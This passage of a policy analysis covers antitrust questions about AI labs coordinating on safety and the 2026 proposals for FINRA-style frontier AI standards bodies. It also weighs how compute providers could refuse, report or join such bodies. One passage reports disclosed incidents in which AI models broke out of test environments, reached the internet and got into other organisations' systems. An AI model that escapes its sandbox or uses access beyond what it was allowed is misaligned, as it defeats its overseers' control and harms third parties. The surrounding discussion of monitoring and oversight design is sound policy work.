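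The developer would first argue that the agreement was illegal per se. The three companies run most of the cloud market, large clusters are scarce, and all three sell AI models or services that compete with the developer's. The closest precedent is *Radiant Burners*, a 1961 case that the Court cited in *Northwest Wholesale*. The maker of a gas burner alleged that an industry association had denied the burner a seal of approval, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas to anyone using it. It also alleged that the association's tests were not objective and that competing manufacturers had influenced them. The Supreme Court held that these allegations, if true, described a per se violation. A developer that distrusted the evaluator could make much the same complaint.

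The cloud companies could answer that they were offering the developer chips on a condition it could easily meet, and that their own models had to pass the same tests. If true, this would help them get the case heard under the rule of reason. If Google exempted Gemini from them, a judge would probably suspect that the agreement was meant to hold back a rival.

They could also point out that the developer could rent from Oracle or CoreWeave, or build its own data centre. But the stronger this defence is, the less the agreement achieves, because a developer with good alternatives doesn't need to accept the tests.

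The cloud companies' most natural defence, that testing prevents disasters, would be hard to make because courts applying the rule of reason weigh effects on competition, not every public benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the ground that cheap engineering could be dangerous. The cloud companies would do better to argue that test results help businesses choose between models, because courts recognise better information as a benefit to competition. Protecting the public from a biological attack is a more important reason for the tests, but it is harder to present as a benefit to competition.

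The developer could then reply that the companies did not need a boycott to get these benefits. They could agree on a common test, publish the results and let each provider decide whom to serve. This would be much safer legally, but each provider would be tempted to take the customer that the others had refused.

| Change to the arrangement | Likely effect on the developer's claim |
| --- | --- |
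| The providers give the developer a fair hearing | Helps to show an honest motive, but gives no immunity under *Northwest Wholesale* |
| A statute tells providers to regulate safety, but no agency reviews refusals | As in *Silver*, protects only what the statute needs, and only if the procedure is fair |
| A statute gives an agency power to review refusals, and the agency regularly does so | Probably blocks the claim under *Gordon* and *Credit Suisse* |
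| Congress writes an express antitrust exemption | Blocks the claim as far as the exemption reaches |
| A law directly orders every provider to refuse untested developers | Removes the need for any agreement among providers |

A direct order is the cleanest solution because each provider would be following the law rather than an agreement with its competitors. But Congress would have to decide what tests to require or let an agency decide. If providers write the conditions themselves, an agency should review both the conditions and individual refusals. Approving only the conditions would leave a gap like the one in *Silver*.

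Congress has passed a narrower exemption for emergencies. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, companies that carry out a government-sponsored voluntary agreement can use it as a defence to antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no less restrictive arrangement would serve the purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. An agreement about AI testing would have to qualify as a matter of national defence, and the government would have to be willing to sponsor it.

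### The dispute over slowing AI in 2026

Antitrust law became a practical issue for frontier developers in September 2026. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Amodei (2026) proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

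OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. Three days later, OpenAI was working on safety measures with its competitors Anthropic and Google, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

Four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Their main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he made them. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI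 and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) adds that the complaint cites a July statement by senior staff at several labs about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

The subscribers who sued object only to an agreement among the companies. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. Proving an agreement may be difficult, because a chief executive can praise a proposal without committing the company to it. A signed pact among cloud firms would be much easier to challenge in court. The alleged harm would also differ, since the subscribers complain about a slower supply of AI products, whereas a developer refused compute would complain that it could not get a necessary input.

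In response to Amodei's request, the Justice Department and the FTC could promise not to sue over safety talks, but they would need authority from Congress to stop private plaintiffs from suing. In August, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) had already discussed a bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported a separate legislative attempt in the Senate.

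FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation and for permission to agree on limits to development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration later called their request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed their own structure for safety talks.

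These critics have a point, since the largest developers could write standards that smaller ones cannot afford to meet. But that risk is a better argument against a broad exemption than against a narrow one, such as an exemption for sharing test methods under an agency's supervision.

Some lawyers think the companies need no exemption for much of this work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing avenues, which offer varying degrees of protection and oversight, leave more room for it than the debate suggests. Anthropic has also taken steps that need no agreement. In his September essay, Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) sets out voluntary actions by Anthropic and proposes principles for legislation.

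For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts how the law should treat competitors who agree that safety requires a slower or coordinated release of new capabilities. One answer it offered them was that no exemption is needed, because existing law can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation on safety. The experts also considered whether the Justice Department and the FTC should give clearer guidance. According to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026), the two agencies were already revising their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000.

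New guidelines could help cloud firms distinguish a common safety test, which they can probably defend, from a joint refusal to deal, which is much riskier. But the guidelines would not bind the courts or prevent lawsuits like the one the four subscribers filed in September.

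## The 2026 plans for a FINRA-style body for frontier AI

In 2026 several AI companies and their leaders proposed private bodies, mostly modeled on FINRA, that would set safety standards for frontier developers. None of the published plans gives compute providers a role. But a provider that wants to refuse service to unsafe developers needs someone else to identify them, and a standards body could do that.

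### From Google's paper to the White House accord

The most detailed plan, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (25 June 2026), proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO), a private body that the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. Google left the choice of agency open, mentioning the departments of Commerce, the Treasury and Energy. Its models for the body include FINRA, the two main stock exchanges and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability rules for the power grid.

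A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. At first, the threshold for a frontier model could be 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. The FARO or a government standards institute would then replace this threshold with a definition based on what a model can do, such as whether it can give expert help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

In its early years the FARO would check procedures more than models. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, and an outside auditor would check once a year whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing a substantially new model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass by following it. Audits of the models would begin once the FARO had adopted standards for them.

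Google's president of global affairs calls the audits voluntary in a summary, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026). Google named no penalty for a member that failed one.

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, went further in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, calling for a standards body that would test models itself, with help from federal agencies and the US national laboratories. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This requirement would cover foreign and open models, but not models below the frontier. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

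The idea quickly won powerful supporters. Fortune (2026) reported praise from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who had generally opposed anything like a licensing regime. Peers, in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, also names as a supporter Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, one of the largest compute providers. Three days after Hassabis published the framework, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

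The government was already arranging early access to models by another route. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a June executive order that directed a group led by the National Security Agency to write a framework for this access. Under the voluntary framework, developers would let the government see their models up to 30 days before release. In a September letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition urged the president to make the framework public.

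In mid-September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The Standards Authority, as they tentatively call it, would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but nobody has said how it would enforce them.

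On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that each company should set up:

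1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. a committee of independent directors that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The arrangement resembles the outside auditors and independent audit committees that US law requires for company accounts. But nobody can punish a company for breaking the accord, whereas an exchange must refuse to list a company that breaks the audit committee rules. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but called it only "a start".

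Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs a government task force that now follows up on the accord. He supervised FINRA as chairman of the SEC from 2017 to 2020. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates that the task force and the companies agreed in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a first meeting of its board committee. There is no deadline for the auditor's findings, so a company can meet every deadline before any auditing has begun.

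### What exists and what the designs would do

In early December 2026, no FINRA-style body existed, though the accord and the task force did. The Standards Authority was a plan known mainly from press reports, the FARO and Hassabis's body were proposals, and no US law required a developer to join anything.

| | Google's FARO | Hassabis's standards body | The three companies' Standards Authority | White House accord |
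| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who belongs | Every company that has developed a frontier model | Developers whose models reach set benchmark scores | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are founding it; terms for others unknown | Six signatories |
| Who pays | Industry | Mostly industry | Not announced | Each company hires its own auditor |
| Who governs | Independent directors and industry representatives | A board that includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not announced | Each company's own directors |
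| Check before release | The developer attests that it followed its framework | Tests lasting up to 30 days | Testing standards, with no details yet | No fixed period |
| Penalty | None named | Eventually, no US release without passing | Not announced | None in law |
| Government's part | An agency oversees the body and can veto its rules | Federal oversight and help with testing | None | A task force agrees dates with the companies |

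Only Hassabis's plan contains a penalty that would hurt a large developer, and that penalty would begin only after the voluntary stage. It is also the only one of the four plans that states a testing period, which is thirty days. That may be enough for a set of prepared tests, but it is short for investigating a surprising result. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, 100,000 rented chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about the same time, so a developer could train another large model while the body was still testing the last one.

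All of these checks come late in a model's life. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from test environments, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. Because these incidents happened during testing, a review shortly before release may come too late to prevent similar ones. The accord does cover training, but only through each company's own controls. A compute provider is involved throughout, because it runs the chips that a developer uses to train and test its models.

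### Why let companies regulate one another?

Google's paper links to a *Lawfare* essay which argues that AI companies can't regulate themselves but should regulate each other. A company has more reason to excuse its own shortcuts than a competitor's. If one developer skips a month of tests, its rivals lose customers to it, and if it causes an accident, they may all face harsher laws. Those rivals also employ many of the people who can recognize skipped tests.

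The Nasdaq dealers of the early 1990s also policed one another, but they punished colleagues who offered customers a better price. Developers could enforce practices that suit all of them, such as keeping incidents quiet. The usual remedy is government supervision, because an agency can reject rules that serve only the members and can act when the body ignores violations. The Standards Authority would not have government supervision in its present form.

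A body without a government supervisor could still do useful work by developing tests, agreeing on what counts as an incident and training auditors, and a later law could adopt that work. Stock exchanges had listing rules for decades before the SEC existed, but they could enforce those rules by refusing to list a company. The Standards Authority has announced no consequences for developers that ignore it.

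### Certification that developers can choose

Another design would leave membership optional and reward developers who joined. The government would authorise and oversee private certifiers, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused with their models. Uncertified developers would remain fully liable.

Whether a developer joins depends on how much it expects to lose in lawsuits. Suppose certification costs $100 million a year, including the cost of delayed releases. A developer that sees a 2% yearly chance of a $20 billion judgment expects to lose $400 million a year, so it would pay for the liability protection. If courts seldom hold developers responsible for what customers do, and the chance is only 0.2%, the expected loss falls to $40 million and the developer stays out. The scheme works best where liability is already strong, but it then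 reduces the liability that people might need to rely on for compensation.

Competition among certifiers could also push standards down. A developer would look for the least demanding certificate that still brought protection, much as General Motors looked to Nasdaq to escape the NYSE's voting rule. Supporters can answer that the government could put a lax certifier out of business by withdrawing its authorisation. The threat to close one of several certifiers is also much more believable than a threat to revoke the registration of FINRA, which nobody could quickly replace.

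Optional certification also helps compute providers, because each could require a certificate in its own contracts without agreeing on anything with its competitors. A provider would still have commercial reasons to make exceptions.

### Five questions about a new regulator

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 Council on Foreign Relations article, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept that a FINRA-style body could be reasonable but list five problems its designers have to solve. Two of the three writers have been senior AI officials at US government agencies.

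The first concern is independence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that sold bonds paid the agencies that rated those bonds, and many high ratings turned out to be worthless. AI developers would create a similar conflict of interest by funding their own evaluators. The article's partial answer is FINRA's requirement that public members hold a majority of its board seats, though FINRA has since reportedly asked the SEC to let it drop that requirement.

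A frontier AI body would face a national security problem that FINRA never had, because its early access to every leading model would make it a prime target for spies and some of its findings might have to stay secret. Google's plan would let staff hold security clearances. Secrecy is manageable for a compute provider, because the provider needs to know only whether a developer has passed.

The FARO may also struggle to gain legitimacy abroad. Google hopes that other governments will accept its verdicts automatically, but Nguyen and colleagues expect allies to be reluctant to trust an American body funded by American companies. If allies don't accept the verdicts, a cloud firm in London or Seoul could lawfully serve a developer that the FARO had rejected.

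The body would also need access to models and people who can test them. Evaluators currently see what a company chooses to show them, under a confidentiality agreement, one release at a time. The voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan would not change that, but a legal duty to submit models would. Talent is harder to secure through law, because most people who can test these models well work for the companies that build them. Google and Hassabis both want industry funding for the body, partly so that it can pay competitive salaries.

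Finally, nobody yet has a settled way to measure whether a frontier model is safe. Models soon get nearly full marks on a benchmark, which then stops distinguishing between them, and a certificate is weak evidence about a model that has changed since the test. Hassabis proposes updating the tests about every three months and eventually keeping some secret from developers. A provider relying on certificates would need to know when each one expired.

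Nguyen and colleagues propose that funders outside the industry pay for defining what "safe" means, while AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Developers then couldn't threaten to cut off funding for the people who write their rules, but there would still be too few people able to write them.

### The fear that large companies will capture it

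Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying the dispute is not about whether AI needs guardrails but "over who writes them".

Hassabis's plan gives this worry some support. The body would develop its first tests in consultation with the existing frontier developers, and write its own only later. A company that reached the frontier in the first year or two would therefore face tests that its competitors had helped to write. Those competitors could emphasise safeguards they already had, or leave out risks they were bad at controlling.

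Google wants special rules for frontier models that could threaten national security or public safety, and mostly existing law for everything else. A critic argues in Tech Policy Press that by drawing the line there, Google "is helping define what counts as an AI problem". Jobs, privacy and discrimination would be outside the FARO's main work.

Google's supporters can reply that a body with a narrow task is easier to staff and hold accountable, and that other agencies already deal with employment and privacy. They can add that Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier protects most small companies. Both replies are fair, but neither helps Cohere if it later trains a frontier model. Public data on how long each company's reviews took and how often the company failed them would help outsiders see whether newcomers were treated worse, but Google's plan would keep final audit reports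 confidential.

Capture can also make rules too weak. With so few members, the body would find it hard to punish any of them. If the five leading developers paid equal shares, the body would lose a fifth of its income by expelling one. FINRA has thousands of members, so losing one firm's fees barely affects its income. The problem would be smaller if each developer owed the full year's fee in advance, even if it later lost its membership.

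### Where compute comes into the plans

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all favoured bodies that could limit access to models they judged too dangerous. Those limits would apply to a model's users, not to its developer's supply of chips. The accord likewise covers how companies control their own models. Google and SpaceX both signed it and rent out compute on a large scale, but they made no promises about the developers they serve. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

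Compute appears in Hassabis's plan as an expense. The body would need a lot of it to test models, which is one reason Hassabis gives for expecting industry to provide most of the funding. The body might therefore rent chips from the companies whose models it tests, and those companies could offer it a discount or make it wait. A guaranteed allotment at a fixed price would prevent both.

There are at least three ways to connect providers to such a body. They could serve only developers it had approved, report those developers' compute use to it, or join it as members.

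#### Serving only developers in good standing

An AI version of FINRA's compulsory membership would work roughly like this:

1. The body keeps a public register of developers that meet its standards.
2. A provider looks up a developer before renting it a large cluster, and again before delivering each new block of chips.
3. If the body finds a serious breach, it marks the developer's entry as suspended.
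4. A government agency reviews the suspension quickly, and providers then withhold new chips or stop existing ones, depending on its order.

A company joins Google's FARO after it has developed a frontier model, and Hassabis's body identifies frontier developers by testing finished models. But a company needs a computing cluster before it can build such a model. If providers could serve only members, no newcomer could qualify, and if newcomers were exempt, the rule would not cover their first frontier model. The body would need to provisionally register any company that planned to use more than a certain amount of compute. This would keep a compute threshold in use even after Google's capability test had replaced it for other purposes.

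The rule would also need a law behind it, because an agreement among providers to serve only registered developers would be a joint refusal to deal. The law would have to cover developers that use their own chips as well.

A ban on releasing unapproved models, as Hassabis proposes, would bind all five leading developers without involving any cloud firm. Withholding compute would add most where a release ban does not reach, such as when a developer uses a dangerous model internally and never releases it, or when a foreign company trains on American chips but sells nothing in the United States. It would also help somewhat with open models. Nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded, but a provider could still refuse the developer chips for its next one.

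The release ban might be enough for an established American developer that obeys court orders, because a court can fine it or order it to withdraw a product, and it has a lot to lose. Cutting off its compute would then be a backup penalty, useful mainly for deterring it from ignoring the body during training, since it would know someone could stop the run.

#### Reporting compute use

Providers could instead tell the body how much compute each large customer used. Nobody would lose service automatically, so a counting mistake would do much less harm than wrongly refusing to serve a customer.

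The body could check what developers told it against the providers' reports. Suppose a developer attests that it followed its safety framework for a new model and says training took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but its providers' reports add up to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP over the same period. The other 6 × 10²⁶ may have gone to experiments and running older models, which is normal, or to training a second large model that the developer never mentioned. The body's staff could not tell which from the totals alone, but they would have a reason to ask the developer.

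Reports would also help the body find members. The body can test a model's capabilities only if it knows the model exists, and a large compute total is a good reason to ask a company what it is building. Inspectors would have to check developers that own their chips.

Providers might also be able to report some incidents. If a cluster that is supposed to be isolated for a dangerous test sends data to outside systems, something has probably gone wrong. The provider could detect this from network traffic without reading the customer's data, as long as the developer had told it at the start of the test that the cluster should be isolated.

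If Google and Meta executives sat on the body's board, OpenAI's figures should go to the supervising agency, or to staff whom the directors could not question about individual companies. The Standards Authority has no supervising agency.

#### Joining as members

FINRA can discipline brokers because they are its members. If compute providers joined the AI body, they would likewise accept its rules, and the body could penalise a provider that kept serving a suspended developer. Providers also know things other members may not, such as how quickly a cluster can be shut down safely.

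The problem with voting is that members would judge their own competitors and customers. Suppose the body has nine industry seats, one for each of the five leading developers and one each for Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. If OpenAI faced a case and recused itself, four of the eight remaining members would be its competitors and four would be suppliers that rent it chips. The competitors may want a harsh penalty and the suppliers a mild one, and Microsoft also owns a large share of OpenAI. A four-to-four tie would be very little evidence of whether OpenAI had broken the rules.

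Giving public directors a majority would dilute these interests, but keeping all industry members out of individual cases would be safer. Providers could then advise on technical rules and accept duties to report and to refuse, without judging their customers. Google would need two sets of obligations, one as a developer and one as a provider.

Reporting would be the easiest of the three links to start with, because providers already keep most of the records and the law would not have to give the body power over anyone's access to chips. Providers could become members at the same time, without votes on individual cases. Refusing service to developers that lack good standing should wait until the body's tests are reliable and an agency can review its decisions within days.

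### What separating the two jobs changes

A provider that sets its own safety conditions has a financial interest in choosing the standard, deciding whether a customer has broken it, and deciding whether to give up that customer's revenue. If an outside body makes these decisions, the provider only has to look up the customer's name and comply with the result. It cannot invent a condition to slow down a rival or quietly waive one for a company in which it owns shares. It can also tell an angry customer that the outside body made the decision.

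The provider could still disobey, but it would be much easier to catch. A regulator could check whether Amazon had supplied a suspended developer using only the register and Amazon's billing records, whereas it would have to understand a safety test to tell whether Amazon had overlooked a poor one.

This affects how large a penalty has to be. In the earlier illustration, suspension cost a provider with Amazon's stake in Anthropic $17.75 billion, so a 25% chance of punishment called for a penalty above $71 billion. If billing records raised that chance to 95%, the figure would be

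$17.75 billion ÷ 0.95 ≈ $18.7 billion.

For a provider without a stake, the necessary penalty would fall from $6.6 billion to about $1.7 billion. Both fines are enormous, so a law might do better to threaten providers with something else, such as losing the right to buy more advanced chips.

A provider separated from the body would still have an interest in the result, but it would apply pressure earlier, when the body is writing its standards or deciding whether to suspend someone. With $17.75 billion at stake, Amazon would have a strong reason to persuade the body that Anthropic's tests were good enough. The body would also depend on developers for most of its money and many of its experts, so weak enforcement could suit the body, the developers and the providers. An agency would have to watch the body closely enough to notice weak enforcement, which the SEC often failed to do with the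 exchanges.

Compliance would be hardest to check at companies that own their chips. If the body suspended Google DeepMind, there would be no rental contract or invoice to show whether Google's data centres had stopped providing it with compute.
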